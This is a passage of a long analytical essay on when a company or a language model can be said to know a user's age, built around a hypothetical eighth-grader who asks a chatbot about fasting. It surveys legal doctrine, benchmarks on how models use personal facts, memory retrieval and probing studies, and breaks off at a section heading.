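The program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always led to the same output, so the majority treated its behaviour as the result of the programmer's decisions. It therefore asked what he knew or believed when he wrote the program and up to the time of the trades. He had not set the fallback price to exploit somebody's mistake, and B2C2 won.

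If a court applied this approach to turn 60, it would examine what the engineers knew, and they had never heard of the eighth-grader. They presumably knew that some children would use the product and that some users would ask about extreme diets, but the *YouTube* case shows that such general knowledge may count for little when a duty concerns a particular person. The approach is also harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer wrote a rule for an eighth-grader asking about fasting.

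Lord Mance, a British judge sitting on the Singapore court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. On his approach, the question at turn 60 would be what a reasonable person would conclude from reading the whole conversation, and the answer is that the user is about 13. The two approaches lead to opposite results on the same facts. Mance's seems better at preventing companies from gaining by automation, but it treats them as knowing what a hypothetical reader would have concluded.

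People sometimes cite another case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), to show that companies answer for their chatbots. Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the airline's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days after his flight. He applied in time with a death certificate, but the airline refused. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline was responsible for all the information on its website.

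*Moffatt* concerns what a chatbot told a customer, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether Air Canada knew anything that Moffatt had typed. A company can be responsible for a false statement on its website even if no one who works there knows about it. The case might help the eighth-grader if she sued over the fasting advice itself, but it would not show that the operator knew her age from what she told the chatbot.

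### Software as part of the company's mind

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, proposed a more radical solution in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He borrowed it from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who had imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he opens the notebook, because he always carries it and trusts its contents. Diamantis argued that a company's algorithms can be part of its mind in a similar way. According to Perrier's summary in *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), this view holds that a company's knowledge includes what its servers, databases and algorithms encode.

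Taken literally, this would make an operator know nearly everything its users had ever typed. The Supreme Court was unwilling to say that the Secretary of Labor knows everything in the reports from retirement plans. But Otto's notebook suggests a narrower version, because Otto relies on it all the time, while an archive of old chats may sit untouched for months. A memory store is much more like the notebook, since software looks up the school year there and the product bases its answer on it without further checks. A court that took the analogy seriously could therefore say that the operator knows what is in the memory store, without saying the same of the archive.

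Mukherjee and Chang are more cautious. They propose using the AI's design and behaviour as evidence about the people who built and deployed it, without treating the AI as a person or as part of one. Its goals would be evidence of their intent, and its safety features of how careful they were. Its ability to predict outcomes would be the measure of what they should have foreseen.

Mukherjee and Chang distinguish two sources of foresight. One is training data. If a model learned from thousands of documents about the dangers of crash diets, its developer could not easily claim to be surprised by those dangers. The other is the risk scores that a system produces as it runs, such as those from OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates text in various categories of harm. Mukherjee and Chang compare these scores to the internal memos about fuel-system risks that courts used against Ford over its Pinto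 car. They also cite a case about tugboats that had no radios to receive storm warnings, and consider an AI developer's position arguably worse than the tugboat owner's because the developer already has the warnings.

Training data suggests that the developer should have known that fasting is dangerous for teenagers, which is only half of what the eighth-grader needs to show. It has no bearing on whether she was a teenager. A risk score for her conversation would be much better evidence, but people at Ford wrote the memos, whereas nobody may have looked at the score. The score shows what the operator could have found out, so Mukherjee and Chang treat it as constructive knowledge.

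A company also has an incentive to use a poor classifier if its knowledge grows with its software's ability to predict. Mukherjee and Chang can answer that weak safety features would count against the company separately. A court would compare the cost of a precaution with the likely harm it would prevent, and a cheap check for stated ages would probably pass that test. But that argument is about carelessness, so it would not help under a law that requires actual knowledge.

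One of their examples shows why the details of a system matter. In October 2023, a pedestrian became trapped under a Cruise self-driving car in a collision, and the car dragged the person along as it pulled over. Its sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software had misclassified the crash as a sideways collision. Asking only whether the car had received information about the pedestrian would miss this error, because the system had the information but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

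### Perrier's score

Perrier tries to turn the extended-mind idea into a number. The thought is that a company's knowledge of a fact depends on how quickly and reliably it could establish that fact. Perrier calls a way of doing so a pipeline: the company retrieves some records, perhaps has a language model generate an answer from them, and verifies the result. Each step can go wrong, and if the errors are independent, the total error is

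ε_tot = 1 − (1 − ε_ret)(1 − ε_gen)(1 − ε_ver)

where the three terms on the right are the error rates for retrieval, generation and verification. The pipeline's score is then

s = (1 − ε_tot) / (1 + T/τ*)

Here T is the expected search time and τ* is a reference time that depends on the context. The company's score for the fact, S, is the score of the best pipeline available to it. The company counts as knowing the fact if S is at least θ, a threshold that reflects the legal standard and the stakes.

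Suppose the operator could search its logs to find out whether the eighth-grader had ever stated an age or school year. The search takes 0.1 seconds, with error rates of 0.05 for retrieval and 0.10 for verification. There is no generation step, so the reliability is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. With a reference time of 1 second, the score is 0.855/1.1, or about 0.78, which passes a threshold of 0.7, the figure Perrier uses in a simulation. With a reference time of 0.1 seconds, the score is 0.855/2, or about 0.43, which is below the threshold, so the operator would no longer count as knowing.

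The user, the logs and the search are the same in both results. With these error rates, the operator passes whenever the reference time τ* is longer than about 0.45 seconds. If a court set τ* to a whole day, a search that took five hours would pass too. No statute or case sets the right figure, so whoever chooses τ* may decide the case. Judges already make similar choices when they decide what is "reasonable", but a judge has to give reasons for calling a five-hour search reasonable. Setting τ* to a day can make the same choice look like a measurement.

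Perrier's simulation compares two imaginary companies that search 62 documents, one by keyword and the other with modern AI tools. In the test for actual knowledge, both found the right documents without error. The company with AI tools took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83. The keyword company took 5.90 seconds and scored 0.63, which was below the threshold, so it did not count as knowing what it had correctly found. The reported scores imply that search times were measured against a reference time of about 10 seconds. This can't be right for actual knowledge, since somebody who spends all afternoon finding a letter and reads it knows what it says. Speed is relevant to whether a company had an excuse for not finding something.

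The error rates can also mislead. Suppose again that 5% of users are under 18, and that an age classifier misclassifies 10% of the children and 10% of the adults. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 45 of the 50 children and 95 of the 950 adults, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. Yet if it ran almost instantly, its score would be about 0.90. Perrier does ask for classifiers to be calibrated, so that one reporting 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. That would help a court assess a particular user, but the formula for s does not include the classifier's confidence about each user.

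### Can an unrun search amount to actual knowledge?

On Perrier's account, a company has actual knowledge only if it ran the search and the search had a good enough validated score. If it could have run the search but didn't, it has at most constructive knowledge. This agrees with the *Intel* decision, under which someone can have very easy access to a fact without knowing it.

Failing to run an easy search could still be evidence of wilful blindness. Perrier imagines a data scientist at a drug company who notices signs of a serious side effect. A simple test would confirm it, but her manager tells her not to run the test. The manager strongly suspects the side effect and takes a deliberate step to avoid confirming it, so the case plausibly meets both parts of the Supreme Court's test for wilful blindness. An operator with no suspicion about the eighth-grader doesn't meet the first part,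 however easy the search.

The harder case is when software has run a search but nobody has looked at the result. Perrier describes a manufacturer whose system monitors a medical device that is supposed to fail less than 0.05% of the time. When the system returns a failure rate of 0.1%, Perrier concludes that the manufacturer has actual knowledge of a possible defect, even if nobody has read the result. By the same reasoning, an operator would have actual knowledge of the eighth-grader's age as soon as a well-tested classifier flagged her account. This reasoning accepts the result of a reliable procedure in place of a person's awareness. A legislature could adopt such a rule, much as the European Union did for clear reports of illegal content, but it would depart from what the *Intel* decision requires.

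The model processed turn 3 again when it computed its answer at turn 60, but that answer was advice about fasting and contained no finding about the user's age. This is a reason to doubt the further argument that the chatbot itself ran the search. A validated score would also require someone to have measured how reliably the model identifies a user's age while answering a different question.

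## When does a model know a fact, and not merely have it in its input?

A photocopier takes in every word of a page, but nobody thinks it knows what the page says. A language model does far more with its input, but it could still have "I'm in eighth grade" in its context at turn 60 without knowing how old the user was. Philosophers disagree about what else knowing requires, but several of their accounts require that the fact affect what the model does, which engineers can test.

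### Five definitions of knowledge

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes five definitions of knowledge from epistemology and sets out what each would require of a language model. Its examples are mostly facts that models learn in training, such as the capital of Germany. The last column below extends the definitions to the eighth-grader.

| Knowledge as | What the model would need | At turn 60 |
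|---|---|---|
| True belief | High confidence in a true statement and everything that follows from it, and no confident belief that contradicts it | Confidence that she is in eighth grade, is a minor and is too young to drive |
| Justified true belief | High confidence in a true statement, plus a rationale | Confidence that she is in eighth grade, with turn 3 as the reason |
| A basic concept that nobody can break down further | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Some component that stores known facts contains her school year |
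| Intellectual virtue | High confidence in a true statement, arising only from an aim at the truth | Confidence that comes from turn 3 and owes nothing to a lucky guess |
| Predictive success | Probably true beliefs about the statement and its relevant consequences | Mostly correct conclusions about what her age means for a fast |

The true-belief definition is strict because it also covers the consequences of a belief. Fierro and colleagues asked a small version of Meta's Llama 3 whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. The model therefore didn't know that platypuses are mammals by the true-belief definition, though it did by the predictive definition, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time. A chatbot could make much the same mistake with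 the eighth-grader by giving her school year correctly when she asks and then recommending a diet meant for adults.

In 2024, Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition got the most agreement, from 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists. Justified true belief got 47% and 57%. Only 11% of the philosophers thought that language models know things now, while 54% thought they don't. The computer scientists split almost evenly, 34% to 31%. More in both groups accepted that models could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). Opinions may well have shifted since the survey.

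Both popular definitions require the belief to come from a suitable source. This requirement is easier to check when the fact is about a user than when it comes from training, because the source is one sentence in the context. A model that assumed everybody with a history essay was about 13 would be right about this user, but only by luck.

### Carrying information and using it

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks a narrower question, which is when a model's activations represent some property of its input. She gives three conditions:

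1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

The information condition is easy to meet. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, smoke carries information about fire. Almost any processing of "eighth grade" would likewise leave a trace from which somebody could recover the phrase. The use condition excludes traces that have no further effect.

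Harding adds the possibility of misrepresentation because people want to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. She imagines a model that marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. A chatbot might similarly misclassify a novelist as a child because a character in the novel is in eighth grade. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) warns that apparent evidence of a young user may be hypothetical, refer to the past or describe someone else.

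*Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the misrepresentation condition and prefers not to tie representation to a particular task. The tie seems useful for chatbots, since a model may use a user's school year to pitch an essay at the right level and then ignore it when the same user asks about fasting. According to *Use and usability* (2026), some philosophers count a state as a real representation only if it plays a part in behaviour, whereas computer scientists use the word more freely. The six questions about turn 60 follow the looser usage, under which a model can represent a fact without using it. Checking for representation usually requires a probe, but anyone who can rerun the conversation can check for use.

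*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four stricter standards for deciding whether a model's internal state works like a belief about what is true. A model can meet each standard to varying degrees. Accuracy means the state is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Coherence means the state stays consistent when the wording changes, so a model that marks "the user is a minor" as true should mark "the user is an adult" as false. Uniformity means the same internal marker works across subjects, such as homework and diets. Use means the state guides what the model writes.

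A probe can be accurate without detecting what it was trained to detect. Other researchers had trained probes that could apparently tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had presumably learned something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences. A detector of young users could similarly react to any talk of school and mistake teachers for pupils.

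### Is the model only continuing a text?

Some critics think words like "belief" don't apply to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no real knowledge because underneath it only predicts sequences. On this view, the model at turn 60 is just continuing a text that contains the words "eighth grade".

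Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching that goal. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, and humans came to keep track of many truths because this helped them do so. Similarly, a model that learns to predict good replies could keep track of who is asking, because a good reply to a 13-year-old differs from a good reply to an adult.

This shows that a model *could* track a user's age, but the evidence on whether models track such things is mixed. *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) distinguishes "instrumental" knowledge, the ability to do tasks well, from "worldly" knowledge, which draws on an internal model of how things are. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it was right every time. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead,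 eight of the ten answers were wrong, although the physics was the same. They also describe a model that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the whole board from the model's activations, and when they altered the board state encoded there, its predicted moves changed to match.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would very likely get the sphere right, but rewording is still a good check of whether a model knows a fact. If a chatbot becomes more careful after "I'm in eighth grade" but not after "I turned 13 last month", it has probably learned to react to the first phrase without learning much about age.

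### Changing one fact

The test of use, which swaps turn 3 for "I'm a retired teacher" and leaves the rest alone, can yield a number. Let R be a type of reply chosen in advance, here any reply that declines to plan the week-long fast. The effect of the user's statement is then

Δ = P(R | "I'm in eighth grade") − P(R | "I'm a retired teacher")

Software picks each token partly at random, so a single reply from each version is weak evidence, and the tester has to run both versions many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model declines in 72 of 100 runs with the eighth-grader and in 31 of 100 runs with the retired teacher. Then Δ = 0.72 − 0.31 = 0.41. The standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/100 + 0.31 × 0.69/100), or about 0.064, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.54. With only ten runs of each version, and seven refusals against three, the interval would run from about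 zero to 0.8.

The comparison with a retired teacher may understate how much the model responds to youth, because a retired teacher is probably over 60 and a week without food is risky at that age too. "I teach eighth grade" would be a closer match because it keeps the words "eighth grade" but changes who they describe. If the model declined in 33 of 100 runs with that sentence, the tester could be fairly confident that those words alone were not producing the effect.

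Holding everything else fixed is hard because the model wrote its replies at turns 4 to 59 with turn 3 already in the context. If it recommended a book "for middle-schoolers" at turn 10, changing only turn 3 leaves a strong hint about the user's age in place, and Δ comes out too small. The tester could instead let the model rewrite everything after turn 3, but then the two conversations diverge for many reasons. Changing only turn 3 measures the sentence's direct effect at turn 60, while rewriting the later turns also includes its indirect effects. A careful tester would probably run both versions.

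### When nothing changes

Suppose the model declines in 33 runs with the eighth-grader and 31 with the teacher. Changing the fact has made no detectable difference. As with a single reckless reply, either the model no longer had the school year, or it had this fact and treated it as irrelevant. If the counts were instead 98 and 97, the model would be declining for nearly everyone, and the tester would need a finer measure, such as whether the reply mentions growth.

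An assistant is often right to treat a personal fact as irrelevant. *PReMind* (2026), which tests assistants that combine images with personal memories, counts it as a fault to bring such facts into answers that don't need them. A user's school year is relevant to a question about a week-long fast, but not to one about the boiling point of water.

A direct question helps separate the two explanations. In a copy of the conversation, the tester replaces the request about fasting with "Roughly how old am I?" If the model answers "13 or 14", the fact survived, but the model didn't apply it to the fast. If the model answers that the user never mentioned it, the fact was probably lost. The tester should also ask the same question in a copy without turn 3, in case the model is guessing from other cues such as the essay.

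Asking for the user's age directs the model to look for it, so a correct answer shows only that the fact was available on request, not that it played any part in the reply about fasting. Some models may also refuse to guess a user's age. Asking the model why it ignored the fact would be much less informative, because its account of its own reasons may be unreliable.

### Dangerous facts from a few turns earlier

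*CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on facts that make an ordinary activity dangerous for one person. In the first of five turns, the user mentions four things about themselves, one of them critical, such as a severe allergy or a phobia. After some trivia questions, the user asks eagerly about an activity that would be fine for most people. For example, a user with a lung disease asks whether to climb Kilimanjaro. The test had five scenarios with 337 cases each, and in some scenarios up to three other people badly wanted the user to join in. A model passed if its reply recognised the danger and took it into account.

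When no one else was involved, the models passed 75.1% of the time on average. Adding one person with a conflicting wish lowered the average by 22.4 points, and with three such people it fell to 43.2%. Three people with unrelated wishes lowered it much less, so the extra text was not the main cause. The models were apparently weighing a friend's love of Pad Thai against a user's peanut allergy, and quite often made the wrong choice.

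The conversations were so short that nothing had dropped out of the context. Alberts and colleagues also largely fixed the failures by adding one sentence that asked the model to consider the user's personal risks and constraints. In a scenario with two other people, this raised the average for six models from 47.8% to 94.6%. Telling the models to be "helpful and harmless" raised it only to 51.5%. So the fact was nearly always available, but the models often didn't apply it until they were told to.

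Scores fell by up to 10.9 points when the critical fact came in the middle of the conversation instead of at the start. The weakest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell to zero, but it had passed hardly any of these cases even with the fact at the start.

*CURATe* has no matching conversations in which the user lacks the allergy, so it doesn't measure Δ. But a reply that names the allergy has clearly drawn on it, so a pass is good evidence of use. The grading is a bigger worry, because Llama 3.1 405B marked all the answers and also ranked best, and a model may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own.

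### Preferences over hundreds of turns

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, looked at much longer conversations. In their test, PrefEval, a user states a preference and later asks a question whose obvious answer would violate it. For instance, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens of other people's real chats between the preference and the question. PrefEval has 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions, with each preference in three forms, from a plain statement to a hint. A model graded the answers, and a hand check of 200 grades found 5% wrong.

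The testers also tried reminding the model, in one sentence, to consider the user's earlier preference. The table gives the share of acceptable answers to questions about restaurants on a trip.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |

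The reminder serves much the same purpose as the direct question about age. At 300 turns, o1-preview followed the preference 14% of the time without the reminder and 98% of the time with it, so it could still find the preference but mostly didn't apply it unprompted. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same pattern at ten turns, but at 300 turns the reminder no longer helped, which suggests that Gemini could no longer find the preference. The two models' failures at 300 turns would have looked alike from the unprompted scores alone.

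Sometimes a model acknowledged the preference and contradicted it in the same answer. When a user later stated preferences about other subjects, the model became more likely to follow the first one. Even a conflicting preference stated earlier made the model more likely to follow the later one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that mentioning several preferences draws more attention to preferences in general. If so, a user who mentions several personal details may be safer than one who mentions a single detail once. But a dislike of jazz matters far less than being 13, and models may well treat the two differently.

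### Newer tests

The models in these two studies are old, but tests from 2026 still find a gap between recalling a fact and acting on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) scores the two separately. The gap was widest for plainly stated preferences, which systems recalled well when asked but applied much less often. Systems were worst at recalling preferences that a user had mentioned in passing while busy with something else, worse even than at recalling preferences they had to infer because the user never stated them. The eighth-grader's school year is the kind of detail that is mentioned in passing, since it came up while she was asking for help with an essay. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) likewise reports that many models don't apply preferences unprompted, and that even capable ones get worse as conversations grow longer and the wording less explicit.

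*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) comes closest to her situation. It added "user is a teen" to requests for recommendations and compared plain requests with versions containing a word such as "explicit" or "vulgar". A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, behaved worse on the plain requests. The same happened when the added line said the user was thirteen or a high-school sophomore. The model seems to have reacted to alarming words in the request more than to the user's age, and a request to lose ten pounds in a week contains no such word. However, the comparison varies the request while keeping the age fixed, so measuring the effect of age would require the same requests from an adult.

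Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of the replies. For 5,657 of the conversations, it rated them again with a profile of what the user had disclosed in earlier chats. About one in four conversations first rated low-risk were then rated high-risk for that user. Ratings changed most for advice on fitness and lifestyle, where the high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points. One of the paper's examples is fasting, which is mostly harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

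The profiles contain what ChatGPT could plausibly have had in its context, but its memory software doesn't retrieve everything from past chats, so we can't conclude that it ignored its context a quarter of the time. A judge that has just read about a user's ulcer may also be quicker to rate a conversation as dangerous, although it did lower the rating of between 6% and 10% of the high-risk conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella think that the model often used earlier disclosures to adjust its tone and content without changing its safety behaviour. *CURATe* makes this plausible, but showing it would require replaying the conversations with the disclosures altered.

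Newer versions of ChatGPT were not clearly better. Without the profiles, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in two of them. The reason is unclear, but it may be partly because newer models refuse less.

### Long contexts since "Lost in the Middle"

A chat of 60 turns is short by today's standards. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens to more than a million. The best-known finding about long contexts comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023). *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) summarises that finding by saying that models answering questions from several documents attended less to information in the middle than at either end.

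This is largely no longer a problem for simple recall. In the usual test, a model has to retrieve one fact from a long stretch of unrelated text. Strong models now get close to full marks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes. If the eighth-grader asked a leading model what school year she was in, it would very probably find the answer wherever turn 3 was in the context.

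Position still matters in harder tasks. In *MGAL* (2026), a test in several languages, accuracy on questions about words and paragraphs was lowest when the answer was in the middle of the document. When models had to fill in a missing sentence, however, most did best in the middle, apparently by matching surface wording. The request about fasting is more like these tasks than like simple recall, because the user doesn't ask about her school year. The model has to recognise that her age matters before looking for it.

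### Where the fact gets lost or overruled

Sometimes the fact never reaches the model. Truncating the oldest turns first would remove turn 3 early. Some authors prefer to cut the middle because models use it poorly anyway. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that this doesn't justify the cut, since a passage that is hard to use can still contain the answer.

Memory software can leave out a fact that it has stored. *Reglos* (2026), a memory system for personal assistants, ranks stored items by several searches, including one by meaning and one by keyword. It combines the rankings with a standard formula, which with equal weights is

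score = Σ 1/(60 + rank)

and passes on only the 45 best items for most questions. Suppose the user asks about fasting in a new chat. A memory that she skips breakfast might come 2nd by meaning and 5th by keyword, for a score of 1/62 + 1/65, or about 0.032. Her school year might come 150th by meaning and not appear in the keyword search at all, which gives 1/210, or about 0.005. If 45 other memories score higher, the model answers without any information about her age.

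*We Are What We Remember* (2026), a study of memory for fictional characters in long dialogues, examined 100 failed replies and found that in 36 the relevant fact had not reached the model that wrote the reply. The other 64 presumably failed after the fact had reached the model. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), which tests assistants that serve groups, memory systems recalled but failed to use between 21% and 27% of the facts tested. For models that had the full context, the figure was 11% to 16%. Supplying the full context therefore seems to roughly halve these failures.

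Stored facts also go out of date. *FinPerMA* (2026) tests financial assistants on users whose circumstances change. Qwen3.7-Max scored 53.4 with the full history and 45.4 with a memory store. After events that should have changed the picture of the user, the scores were 51.9 and 38.9. Another store matched the full history on plain facts but scored 31.9 on users' preferences, compared with 52.9 for the full history. A store of this kind might keep "eighth grade" and lose the more scattered signs that a user has been eating less and less.

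Even when a fact is in the model's input, other text there can keep the model from using it. *The First Drop of Ink* finds that the harm from distracting text is not proportional to its amount, so testers can't assume that halving the distracting text halves the risk. How memories are organised also seems to matter. *PRAGMA* (2026) describes systems that retrieved every relevant piece of a user's history but left much of it out of the answer, while systems with fewer but better organised memories often gave fuller replies.

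Finally, other instructions can override the fact. In *CURATe* the competing pressure came from friends' wishes, but it can also come from an operator. A diet app's operator might use the system prompt to tell the model to give every user the plan they ask for. Well-meant instructions can have a similar effect. *Reglos* tells its model not to assume preferences from demographics or stereotypes. That is sensible for recommending music, but a model could over-apply it and treat a 13-year-old's request for a fast like anyone else's. The tester can check for this by rerunning turn 60 without the instruction. If the model then starts to decline for the eighth-grader but not for the teacher, her age was available all along, and the operator's instruction had kept the model from acting on it.

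## Can a model's internal activity show what it has registered about a user?

The model may have inferred that the user was young even if changing turn 3 doesn't change the reply at turn 60. Researchers usually look for signs of this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property of the user from the model's activations.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for youth and has many conversations with users whose ages she knows.

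1. She runs each conversation through the model and saves the activations at one layer and one token. In a mid-sized model this gives a list of about 5,000 numbers.
2. She labels each list "minor" or "adult".
3. A program assigns a weight to each position in the list and adjusts the weights until the weighted sum is high for minors and low for adults.
4. She tests the probe on conversations that she kept out of the training.

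For a list of activations x and weights w, the probe's output is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

where w·x is the weighted sum. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The language model itself stays the same throughout. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, from "adult" towards "minor", which researchers can use later to change what the model does.

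### Probes for age, gender, education and status

The best-known probes for facts about users are now quite old. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues wanted to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. They studied four attributes in Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B: age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

The researchers found no suitable labeled conversations with real users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play the users. They told the model, for example, that the user was male and that the conversation should reflect this. This produced 13,900 conversations. GPT-4's guesses of the users' age groups from the text matched the assigned labels 88% of the time. Most mismatches were between the age groups for children under 13 and adolescents, and the eighth-grader is near that boundary.

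Chen and colleagues added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained "reading probes" on the activations at the last word of that sentence. At the best layer, these probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for status. But the added sentence prompts the model to work out the user's age, much as a direct question would. "Control probes" used the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers. They were right between 91% and 96% of the time, and they are closer to measuring what we want to know about turn 60.

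The probes also ran while 19 people chatted with the model. After six turns, they were right 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. Guessing "adult woman with a college education" every time would have averaged about 86%, because all 19 participants had degrees, 11 were women, and probably none was over 64.

### How much does the wording give away?

The role-played users had instructions to reveal their attributes, so the text alone may have been enough to identify them. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* with a classifier that had no access to the language model and used only the frequencies of words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters in the released conversations.

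| Attribute | Wording-only classifier | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The wording-only classifier did about as well as the reading probes, whose scores all fell within its 95% confidence intervals. It did slightly better than every control probe.

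Chen and colleagues considered whether their probes were only picking up the raw text, but thought this unlikely because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers of the model. However, a probe reads the activations at a single token, and the model needs several layers to bring information there from earlier words. Accuracy could therefore rise with depth even if the probe was only detecting words that hinted at the user's traits.

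Garg proposes judging every probe against two reference points. The floor is how well one can predict the property from a simple, stated set of inputs, here the wording. The ceiling is how well one could predict it from everything the model received. For a numerical target T, such as the user's exact age, and simple inputs O, the floor is

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

or the share of the variation in T that O accounts for. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. For categories such as age groups, Garg uses accuracy instead. The gap between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

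U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means that the probe does no better than the wording, and a U of 1 means that it recovers everything there was to find. Nobody knows the true ceiling for users' attributes, so Garg sets it to 1. For gender, this gives

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

The paper reports 0.27, and rounding explains the difference. Neither figure is reliable, because the 95% interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, which would put U anywhere from about 0.45 down to zero. The reported U is 0.11 for age, 0.14 for status and −0.24 for education. With so little room above the floor, a few conversations can change U substantially, so Garg relies on the plain comparison of accuracies here.

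A classifier that used only the wording relied partly on the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When trained on conversations by GPT-3.5, it was right only 76% to 90% of the time on those by Llama-2-Chat.

Garg states that the published scores neither establish nor rule out that the model had a picture of its user, because the conversations were designed to show the answer. A fair test needs conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

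Other probes pass the same test. In the model trained on Othello moves, a simple probe was right 99% of the time on whether a square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. A classifier that used who had placed each disc, but not which discs had since flipped, was right about 81% of the time, which gives the probe a U of 0.92. Probes for whether a statement is true also hold up when they are trained on one subject and tested on another. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probes were right 97% of the time on Spanish–English translations, while the wording-only classifier was right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

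The eighth-grader states her school year outright in turn 3, where a text search for "eighth grade" finds it, so the floor is close to 1 and a probe can hardly beat it. A probe that reads "minor" at turn 60 would show that information from turn 3 had reached the point where the model composes its answer. That is useful to know, but it is little evidence that the model had gone beyond the phrase itself. If she had mentioned only a locker combination and a bedtime rule, a simple classifier would have had fewer clues to her age, and a correct probe reading would be better evidence that the model represented her as young.

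### Stated facts against stereotypes

Research on stereotypes comes close to such a test. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on small versions of Gemma, Llama and OLMo. The simulated user began either by stating a personal detail, such as being 16 years old, or with a plain greeting. Six rounds of questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits followed. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions and included "no information" as a possible output.

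The models mostly retained what users had stated. At the end of conversations on neutral topics, Llama's probe still identified the user's group correctly more than 90% of the time, but the accuracy of OLMo's probe fell to 67% for age.

The models also made inferences from stereotypes. When users said nothing about their race but asked about things like miso soup, the probe on Gemma classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. A word-counting classifier trained the same way would have had little basis for linking soup to any group, so the link almost certainly came from the model. Asking the models would rarely have revealed it, because when the simulated user asked "What is my race?", they named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time.

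Stereotypes sometimes overrode what the user had said. Llama's probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations whose topics didn't fit stereotypes of the user's stated gender. For several groups, Gemma's probe gave the stereotyped identity more often than the stated one. Llama's and OLMo's errors were mainly about gender, so a stated school year might be overridden less often, but fifty turns about mortgages could still weaken the model's representation of it.

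In neutral conversations where the user had given no age, the probes' readings for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child". The probes were trained on short introductions, and after a few rounds of chat the conversations no longer resembled that training data. A reading of "child" at turn 60 could be the same kind of error, so it may not be reliable evidence of what the model has registered about the user's age.

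### What real conversations reveal

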